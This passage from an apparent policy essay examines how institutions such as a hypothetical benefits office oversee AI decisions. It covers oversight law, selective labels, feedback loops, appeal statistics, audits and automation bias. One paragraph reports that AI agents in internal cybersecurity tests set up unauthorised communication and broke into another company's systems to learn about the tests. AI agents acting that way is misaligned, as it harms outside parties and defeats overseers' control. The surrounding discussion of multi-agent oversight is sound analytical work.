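If this view is right, an institution that adopts an algorithm should find a larger share of its mistakes than before. If the benefits office's software wrongly refused 200 claims a month, the office would have to find at least 134 of those errors to improve on the two thirds it found before, and only a random audit would show whether it had.

The office should also fix faults faster once they are found, and later checks should confirm that the repairs worked for unusual claims as well as ordinary ones. Noise should fall without an increase in mistakes that affect all similar claimants. In courts, the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated would have to appear in randomised trials with real judges, and on outcomes that people care about as well as those that are easy to record. The view would be hard to defend if institutions usually left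 their software untested even when it was easy to test and repair, or knew about its faults and didn't fix them.

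## The view that oversight rules and institutional design decide the outcome

Two benefits offices could buy the same software and get opposite results. Suppose it wrongly refuses 200 people a month at each office, including 60 workers who are paid every four weeks and had two paydays that month. The first office randomly audits one refusal in ten. It finds about 20 wrong refusals a month, about six of them from this group, so somebody soon notices the pattern. The second office relies on appeals alone, and lets half its appeals staff go when the number of successful appeals falls.

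On the third view, oversight rules and institutional design matter more than the technology. Whether AI harms or helps an institution depends on who checks decisions, what they can see and what they have the power to change. This view is hard to refute, because after any failure someone can blame the rules. It becomes testable only when its supporters name the right rules in advance. They should then expect the same software to do well under those rules and badly without them, whereas Hartzog and Silbey expect it to do damage even in well-run institutions.

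### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, set out the broadest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to spread and stayed under human control. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own effects on society.

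The main historical example given for this view is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. If the same is true of AI, a benefits office that adds AI software to its old claim form will gain little, because the form will still have only one box for "income this month".

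Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer. A hospital that trusted the test results and never checked the tool's alerts against its own patients would not have known how many cases the tool missed.

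They think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to the AI, or having a person approve everything it does. Approving everything gives up most of the benefit of automation, so the person starts approving without checking or the institution loses out to a less careful rival. There are many methods between these extremes, most of them borrowed from older kinds of engineering. The benefits office could audit past decisions and monitor new ones. It could install a circuit breaker that stops automatic refusals if their number jumps in a week, and a fail-safe that keeps paying the old rate whenever the software breaks down. It could also prevent an agent that calculates income from changing anyone's housing payment.

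Whether an institution does any of this depends on its incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of the incentive to control AI, since badly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. They concede that the same did not happen with social media, partly because social harms are so hard to trace to a particular product.

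The benefits office is in a worse position than either, because the cleaner cannot take her claim to a competitor, people who give up leave no sign that the office was wrong, and each wrong refusal saves money. Public offices therefore need outside rules more than the essay's general optimism about markets suggests.

### Reform and resilience

In November 2026 the same two writers and a colleague announced a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Technological determinists take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People with the opposite view understand the obstacles well but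 treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. Kapoor and his co-authors want more people to take both seriously, which means protecting institutions as a source of stability while reforming them.

On drug development, for example, Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether testing itself could become faster. The debate often stops before that question, with determinists saying that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and others replying that clinical trials take years however quickly a computer finds the drug. In the benefits office, the equivalent bottleneck is the appeal. If each month the software refuses 60 workers who are paid every four weeks, and the first appeal takes six months, 360 people will have lost money before anyone with authority hears of the fault. Faster appeals would help them more than slightly better software.

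Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The 2025 essay uses Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Risk analysis and precaution involve judging how dangerous a technology is before anyone uses it, and liability makes somebody pay for harm afterwards. A resilient institution prepares to limit damage that it cannot predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of resilience measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful events and more technical expertise in government.

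These measures make sense on almost any view of AI, which is part of their appeal. But neither work shows that an institution found more of its mistakes after adopting them. The 2025 essay is explicitly a statement of a worldview, and the 2026 piece outlines planned research.

### What the law requires

Most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI are still voluntary, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, also covers particular uses of AI. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

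Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, so a clerk who has ninety seconds per claim and a supervisor who discourages overrides would be unlikely to qualify.

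Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Some of the data can come from the institutions that use the system. The Article does not require random audits, however, and if the benefits office sends its supplier only the number of successful appeals, the supplier will be misled in the same way as the office's managers.

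Under Article 73, the supplier must report a "serious incident" to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases, then investigate and take corrective action. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One miscalculated benefit claim would probably not count, though 60 a month might if they added up to unlawful discrimination. Somebody would first have to notice that the 60 errors were connected.

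None of these duties binds the office yet. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has moved the date to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they are delayed too. The 2024 text also gave public authorities that already had such a system until August 2030 to comply.

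The delay has not satisfied people who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time.

The cleaner has some rights under data protection law. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises the automated decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice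 ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An office therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a clerk pass on the software's answer.

The United Kingdom kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, institutions there have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records, which would matter for many disability claims. The new law counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Clicking "confirm" without considering the case should not be enough, but courts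 have not yet decided how much more a clerk must do.

Narayanan and Kapoor dislike laws that classify decisions as either fully automated or not. Under these laws, an office that carefully audits and monitors its software can face the same burden as one that does nothing, so offices have less reason to try new kinds of oversight. They also think it may be a mistake to label a whole field, such as benefit decisions, high-risk, because its tasks range from deciding claims to reading scanned text. The AI Act partly meets this objection by exempting some narrow procedural tasks.

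### What the person in the loop is for

Supporters of this view disagree about whether requiring a "human in the loop" does much good. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase for someone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, and they complain that lawmakers rarely say what that person should do. They list nine roles the person might fill: correcting mistakes, keeping things going when the system fails, supplying reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, explaining the system to its users, or keeping a job that would otherwise disappear.

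These jobs can conflict. A clerk who gives each claimant a proper hearing will check fewer files, and one who takes the blame for the software's decisions may have no power to change them. If the benefits office writes only that "a member of staff is involved in every refusal", the public may assume that someone checks payslips when the clerk only reads out the result on the telephone.

Crootof and colleagues say the usual mistake is to assume that combining software with people will give both the consistency of software and people's understanding of context. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Under a law based on this assumption, the clerk who would have seen the two payslip dates may stop looking for them once the software has produced a total, leaving the office with a wrong calculation and without the clerk's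 attention.

They would regulate the technology's design, the people working with it and the organisation around them, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They present the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to do this. The final Act at least requires institutions to give overseers training and authority. The three take no common position on whether a machine should make a given decision, and say in a footnote that they "generally can't agree with each other" on such questions.

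### Making the institution prove its case

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, is more critical of oversight duties. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined more than forty such policies and argued that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which experiments suggest people do badly. The policies can then make matters worse, because a government agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who reviews its output. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame, while the managers who bought the system and the company that sold it avoid it.

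Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a supplier to make effective oversight possible, but doesn't require anyone to show beforehand that the clerks using a particular system will catch its mistakes.

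One objection is that proof takes time and that the existing office also makes mistakes, which leave 100 people a month without their money. If staff could still find two thirds of the errors after the new software arrived, that number would fall to about 67, so each month of delay would leave about 33 more people without their money. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of caution, and quote the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's complaint about government's "procedure fetish". But if staff found only a quarter of the errors, launching the software would harm 50 more people a month than waiting. Green's point is that nobody can tell which will happen without testing the oversight. A short trial on part of the caseload would supply much of the evidence with only a modest delay. It also seems fair to hold the clerks' present way of working to the same standard, which Green's proposal does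 not do.

### Two proposals from 2026

Green's test assumes that the office has already decided where to put its checks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a method for deciding this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. An "anchor" is any point where outside information or human authority enters an automated process. The first step is to ask whether the system's own records contain what a checker needs. Someone reading a bibliography cannot tell a real reference from a well-made fake, and neither can a second reader of the same page, so someone has to search the literature. Likewise, if benefits software stores only a monthly total, anyone checking it needs the payslips.

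They then work out how far apart to place the checks. If each step of a task is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. An institution picks the lowest probability it will accept, *τ*, and the longest permissible run is

*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* at 95% and *τ* at 50%, that gives 13 steps. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check repairs a faulty run 99% of the time, the chance that at least one check leaves an error unrepaired is at most about 4%.

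Li and colleagues chose these figures as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the 99%. If the checks repaired a faulty run only half the time, the risk could be as high as 89% under the same formula. They accept that each institution would have to measure both probabilities, and they leave open whether checks along the way are worthwhile. They also sort tasks into five tiers, from proofs that a computer can verify to decisions that an accountable person must sign, using only rough grades of high, medium and low.

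Their claim that human judgement is a "structural requirement" is narrower than it sounds. The mathematics shows that a checker sometimes needs information from outside the system, and a sensor or a database could supply it. They argue that human judgement is indispensable for setting and revising the system's goals, but that follows from their assumption that the system serves human purposes. They would let machines do routine checking wherever someone has shown that this works.

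Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, starts from a case in which the rules failed. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information about the tests. Törnberg concludes that aligning each agent separately is not enough, and proposes seven principles for the rules under which agents work together. The principles include authority that others can contest, rewards for finding errors, human control over goals, and regular revision of the rules.

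The principle of independent judgement matters most for the benefits office. Suppose one agent decides claims, a second reviews them and a third handles appeals. If all three run on the same model, they may all add up the cleaner's payslips the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the total is right. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each one's opinion before it sees the others'.

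Törnberg presents all seven principles as hypotheses and reports no experiments. The plan is to give matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules and compare how many errors they find, which would be much harder with groups of people. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that Törnberg designed and runs, already uses several of the rules, but it has no comparison group. Even a successful experiment would not show whether the same rules work in an office where agents and clerks share the job. It could measure whether the agents kept to their goals but not, as Törnberg points out, whether those goals were legitimate.

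## Whether the institution still learns when it is wrong

The three views disagree about how many of an institution's mistakes come to light after it adopts AI. An institution can't settle this by counting the mistakes it knows about, because that number can stay level or fall while the total rises. The benefits office needs to know about the people it wrongly refused who never came back, but its ordinary records contain very little about them.

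### Outcomes that nobody records

When the office pays a claim, it can later compare the claimant's tax records with what she declared, and may find that it should have refused her. When it refuses a claim, it closes the file without a similar check. This is the problem of selective labels, which Kleinberg and colleagues met in their bail study. The labels, meaning the recorded outcomes that a model learns from, exist only for the cases that a decision allowed to proceed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever organisations screen people in or out. A bank sees whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a hospital gets a diagnosis only for the patients it tests.

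Staff in the benefits office check claims that were paid but not claims that were refused, so the only mistakes they find are claims they should have refused. If a developer retrains the software on those checks, each correction makes it stricter, because the data include no wrongly refused claims that would make it more lenient.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right one as its settings allow. Put in terms of loans, their example has two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. Nine in ten are of kind A and the rest are of kind B. The model has one setting, with a minimum of zero, and higher values favour kind B more. With complete data, the best setting is zero, and the lender accepts everyone. But a lender that starts at any higher setting accepts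 only kind B, sees that they all repay, and retrains the model to favour kind B even more, until the setting reaches its maximum. The lender then rejects nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its records show a perfect repayment rate.

The remedy they propose uses the applications of the people the lender turned down. For each of them, the lender sets a highest and a lowest plausible chance of repayment, *u* and *l*, and trains the model on the worst case in that range. For a common kind of model, one round of retraining then lands within this distance of the model that complete data would have produced:

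(*R*/*γ*) × the average of (*u* − *l*) over all applicants, counting accepted applicants as zero.

*R* limits the size of the numbers that describe an applicant, and *γ* measures how sharply the training penalises a move away from the best setting. The possible error therefore grows with the share of people refused and with how little anyone knows about them. In a simulated lending market, the method did almost as well as retraining on complete data. However, someone has to supply the range. An office that has never reviewed its past refusals might only be able to justify a range of 0 to 100%.

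### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it forecast. The change can make a prediction come true or make it wrong, as when drivers hear that a traffic jam is predicted and take another road.

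In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem its modern form and named it performative prediction. They asked what happens if an institution keeps retraining its model on the newest data while people keep reacting to the newest model. According to Valdrighi and colleagues' summary, the process settles down if *εβ*/*γ* is less than one. Here *ε* is how much the population shifts when the model changes, *β* is how strongly a shift in the data alters the training signal, and *γ* is the same quantity as before. Each adjustment is at most *εβ*/*γ* times the previous one, so if the ratio is a half, an adjustment of 8 is followed by adjustments of at most 4, 2 and 1.

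Perdomo and colleagues call the model at the end of this process stable, because it fits the data it helps to produce. A stable model can still be a bad one, since an untried model might have led to better results. The guarantee also assumes that the institution sees what happened to everyone, and Valdrighi and colleagues show that it can fail when outcomes are missing for the people refused.

Medicine has the clearest examples of accurate predictions that do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend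 to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. Without it they die even sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups and makes the model appear better at predicting who will survive.

They prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. They also prove that if a model was calibrated before the hospital used it and is still calibrated afterwards, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed only treatments that made no difference. (A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of survival, 30% survive.) A hospital that checks only whether its model is still accurate could therefore keep a harmful model and throw out a useful one.

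*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose predictions affect the data it is later retrained on. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital's cut-off for ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine puts oxygen into the blood, is 10%, so similar patients stop getting it, and they die. When the model is retrained on the new records five years later, it gives such patients a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell from its own records because it stopped giving ECMO to these patients.

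The opposite feedback loop makes an accurate model appear to fail. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will soon collapse and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this might partly explain the poor results of Epic's sepsis tool, though it seems to explain the tool's false alarms better than the cases it missed.

Something similar could happen if the benefits office used software to predict which claimants would abandon their claims, and staff put those claims at the back of the queue. The long wait would make more of these people give up, so the prediction would look accurate.

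### Looking where the records point

An institution with limited staff has to choose where to look for problems, and it usually looks where it found them before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the consequences with an urn of coloured balls, red for one area and black for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area that matches its colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

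Suppose patrols find crime on 10% of visits to the red area and 11% of visits to the black area. A fair split, in proportion to those rates, would send about 48% of patrols to the red area and 52% to the black. In the model, the black area eventually gets all of them. Each crime found there makes another visit more likely, until the police stop visiting the red area and can no longer learn about crime there. Even if the two areas have identical crime rates, the final split depends on luck and on how much weight each area had at the start.

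Estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, implied that the area with more drug use should receive 56.7% of patrols, but in simulation it ended up with 100%. Including crimes that residents report makes the feedback loop much weaker. If these reports supply half the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area about 60% of patrols, assuming that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

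A simple correction cancels out the extra attention. If patrols visit an area 90% of the time, the analyst discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right split between areas. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a similar fix for hospitals, which could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. Both fixes leave less data to learn from.

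Feedback loops can arise without machine learning. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse over a longer one. In some runs the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier research on other cities had found. This is only a simulation, but it is evidence against assuming that an institution's older methods were free of feedback loops.

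The benefits office could fall into the same loop when it checks its own work. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong at one branch and 11% at another, and the office sends its checkers wherever earlier checks found the most mistakes. Soon all the checkers would be at the second branch, and the first would appear to make no mistakes.

### People who give up

Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who used only crimes that victims had reported, so patrols could not distort the data. The software still predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people seldom went to the police, whatever the actual crime rate, because unreported crimes were missing from its data.

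Institutions make the same mistake with appeals. A worse benefits office might also wrongly refuse 300 people a month but learn of its mistakes only through appeals. If one in fifty of those people appeals, and all who appeal win, the office sees 300 ÷ 50 = 6 mistakes a month. New software then doubles wrong refusals to 600, while total refusals stay at 3,000. The office also moves appeals to an online form that many claimants can't finish, and now only one in a hundred wrongly refused people appeals. The office still sees 600 ÷ 100 = 6 mistakes a month, so its managers could truthfully report that successful appeals have not risen since the software arrived.

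| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals a month | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 600 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Mistakes the office sees through appeals | 6 | 6 |
| Mistakes expected in a random audit of 200 refusals | 20 | 40 |

The share of appeals that succeed wouldn't help either, since it is 100% in both months.

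Many older Americans have private Medicare Advantage plans instead of the government's own Medicare scheme. These plans often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

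It would be wrong to conclude that four out of five denials were mistakes. If *x* is the share of mistakes among the denials that nobody appealed, and every overturned denial was a mistake, then the share of mistakes among all denials is

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *x*.

About 9% of all denials were overturned on appeal. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, so the total share of wrong denials could be anything from 9%, if none were, to 98%, if all were. The error rate among unappealed denials is probably well below the 80.7% of appealed denials that were overturned, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors have more reason to appeal. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Even the 9% is uncertain because, as KFF points out, an insurer may reverse a denial simply because the doctor has now sent a missing document.

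A random sample of decisions shows how often an institution is wrong much better than appeals do. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2022), examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. In 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed. The two figures cover different years, and the second includes refusals to pay for care already given, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

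The lower figure is not very reassuring. Insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests in 2018. If 13% of those also met the rules, insurers wrongly denied about 195,000 requests. They overturned only 86,193 denials on appeal that year, so appeals would have corrected fewer than half of the mistakes.

A later HHS OIG report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), looked at requests made in June 2024 to move patients into skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. The inspector general was concerned about the 82% that no one appealed. The wait may be one reason people don't appeal. According to AHCA/NCAL's *ICYMI*, a summary by the nursing home industry's trade body, a decision took six days on average and ten or more in 17% of cases, which kept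 patients in hospital.

How often appeals succeed also depends on who hears them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. If an insurer upholds a Medicare Advantage denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives insurers a reason to review appeals more carefully. Medicare Advantage may therefore have the highest overturn rate because it has the best appeals system, not because its initial decisions are the worst. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

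These figures don't show which denials involved AI, so they are evidence about appeals in general. They would be just as misleading to an institution that used them to judge its software.

### Finding the mistakes that nobody reports

A random audit is the most direct solution. If auditors at the benefits office re-examine 200 of the month's 3,000 refusals, they can expect to find 20 mistakes before the software is introduced and 40 after. The counts will vary by chance, but usually only between 12 and 28 before and between 29 and 51 after, so one audit would normally reveal the increase that appeals had hidden. Since the auditors check one in 15 refusals, finding 40 mistakes gives an estimate of 600 wrong refusals a month.

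An audit can also uncover the causes of mistakes. HHS OIG's reviewers found that insurers were applying clinical criteria not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Insurers had also denied some requests for lack of documents when the records on file were sufficient.

At two hours a file, auditing 200 refusals a month would take 400 hours, or about two and a half full-time staff. A sample of this size is also poor at finding rare faults. If one fault affects 15 people a month, there is more than a one in three chance that none of them will be in the sample. The office could add a second sample of unusual claims, as long as it kept the two separate and used only the random one to estimate the overall error rate. The auditors will also miss some mistakes, and the office can estimate how often by planting known mistakes among the files.

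An audit works well for benefits decisions because the right answer is usually in the documents. A bank can't tell from rereading an application whether someone it refused would have repaid. To find out, it has to lend to a few people it would normally refuse, some of whom will default. A court would have to release some defendants it would otherwise have jailed, and they may harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

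*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a less demanding partial substitute, which is to compare people who decide similar cases differently, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with lenient and strict judges. An institution that uses a single system for every case removes the inconsistency between decision-makers, but it also loses the information that comes from comparing them.

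Audits don't show whether the old way of working would have done better. Wrong refusals might have doubled because the software is bad, because the rules changed that month, or because more people with irregular pay were claiming. A holdout can separate these explanations. The office sends 500 of its 10,000 claims, chosen at random, to clerks who work without the software, and audits refusals in both groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a version for hospitals, in which randomly chosen doctors or teams get the model, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes.

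People in a holdout may get worse decisions. If clerks wrongly refuse 3% of claimants and the software only 2%, about 15 of the 500 people in the holdout each month will be wrongly refused instead of 10, so five more people go without money so that the office can learn. If the software wrongly refuses 6%, the holdout protects about 15 people a month from wrongful refusal. The main justification for a holdout is that the office doesn't know beforehand which is true. Once the answer is clear, a large holdout is hard to defend, though a small one would still show whether the software had got worse. The office could reduce the harm by auditing every refusal in the holdout and quickly paying anyone it had wrongly refused.

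Balcarcel and colleagues are less enthusiastic about randomised trials as a routine check, because trials can be expensive or unethical, and can take so many years that the model is out of date when the results appear. These objections are stronger for a hospital trial that needs patients, consent and long follow-up than for a trial in an office that decides 10,000 claims a month.

Outcome follow-up means finding out later what happened to people, including those the institution refused. Six months on, the benefits office could check the tax records of a sample of refused claimants. Even if the cleaner had never complained, her records would show that her average earnings had been under the limit all along. Telephone calls could reveal debts and evictions that aren't in tax records, but the people in the most trouble may be the hardest to reach, so follow-up may miss them too. It is also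 slow and intrudes on people's privacy. Comparing results before and after a new system is cheaper than a trial, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes at the same time can distort the comparison.

All these checks work better if staff record their reasons when they decide. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that missing outcomes are harder to correct for when the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the data. A judge may have jailed one defendant and released another with a similar criminal record because of how they behaved in court, but an analyst who has only the records will treat them as alike. In the benefits office, a clerk would note the pay dates she saw and why she departed from a recommendation, and the software would log its inputs and version. At a minute per claim, this would take 167 hours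 a month. Much of that time would be wasted if clerks pasted in the same sentence every time, so the office should ask for specific facts and keep the payslips.

### Using AI to improve feedback

AI could also recover some of the detail that, as Argyris observed, managers' summaries leave out. A language model could read every complaint, appeal and phone note, and group those that describe the same problem in different words. Twelve letters about four-weekly pay, spread across six branches and filed under "income query", might then be reported to the head of claims as one fault.

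There is little evidence yet on how well this works, and Johnson argues against it in *How does your organization know it's wrong*, an essay in a newsletter about technology and organisations. Johnson wants staff to have an easy way to report that something feels off, without filling in a form or justifying themselves. One hunch means little, but thirty people with the same hunch should get attention. Johnson would not let AI summarise these reports, because that would rebuild the loop they were meant to break. A reasonable compromise is to let the model sort the letters and have people read the originals of those it marks as important, along with a random handful of the rest.

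A model that reads complaints can't find mistakes that people don't complain about. In the example, the office receives six successful appeals a month, which one officer could read in an afternoon. A chatbot that helped people appeal would do more. If one in twenty of the 600 appealed instead of one in a hundred, the office would see 30 mistakes instead of 6. Managers would have to understand why the number had risen, or they might think the software had become five times worse. According to KFF, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, so a count of successful appeals over those years would have been misleading in the same way.

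AI could also search all 3,000 refusals for likely mistakes, which no team of auditors has time to do. But if staff checked only the files the AI picked, and a developer retrained it on their findings, the AI's own choices would determine what it learned from, as in Ensign and colleagues' urn model. Checking a random sample of refusals as well would show what the search was missing.

Software has a clear advantage over clerks in a holdout because the office can run it on the same 500 claims without acting on the results, then review every claim where its decision differed from the clerk's. Some will be claims that the clerk paid and the software would have refused. Auditors can check whether those claimants were entitled to the money, so the office would learn about the software's wrong refusals before they affected anyone.

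## Whether reviewers, human or AI, catch the errors

An institution can learn from random audits how many mistakes it makes, but usually after the mistakes have hurt someone. Reviewers are supposed to catch them before a decision takes effect. Suppose the benefits office's software decides all 10,000 claims in a month and wrongly refuses 200 people, and clerks review every decision before the letters go out. The clerks catch 80 of the mistakes (40%) but also overturn 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions (1%). The office ends the month with 200 − 80 + 98 = 218 wrong decisions, 18 more than without review.

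Three quantities decide whether review reduces the number of errors: the share of decisions that the software gets wrong (*e*), the share of those that reviewers put right (*c*), and the share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil (*f*). Review helps if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When the software is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers reduce errors only if the share of its errors they catch (*c*) is more than 49 times the share of its correct decisions they wrongly change (*f*). The clerks catch 40% and wrongly change 1%, a ratio of only 40, so they add more errors than they remove. They would reduce errors if the software were sufficiently worse, and would add even more if it were better.

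| Wrong decisions by the software | Mistakes the clerks fix | Correct decisions they spoil | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 160 | 96 | 336 |
| 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 | 130 |

A wrong refusal can make someone lose her home, which is worse than a wrong payment that the office may get back. If most of the 98 spoiled decisions were payments to people just over the income limit, review could be worthwhile even though the total number of errors went up. But the office has to know about the 98 to judge that, and a manager who counts only the mistakes that reviewers caught will miss them.

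### Experiments with faulty advice

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

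A language model's errors can also mislead doctors, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The second score averages over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice the overall difference of 11.6 percentage points. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial can't show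 whether flawed advice was worse than none.

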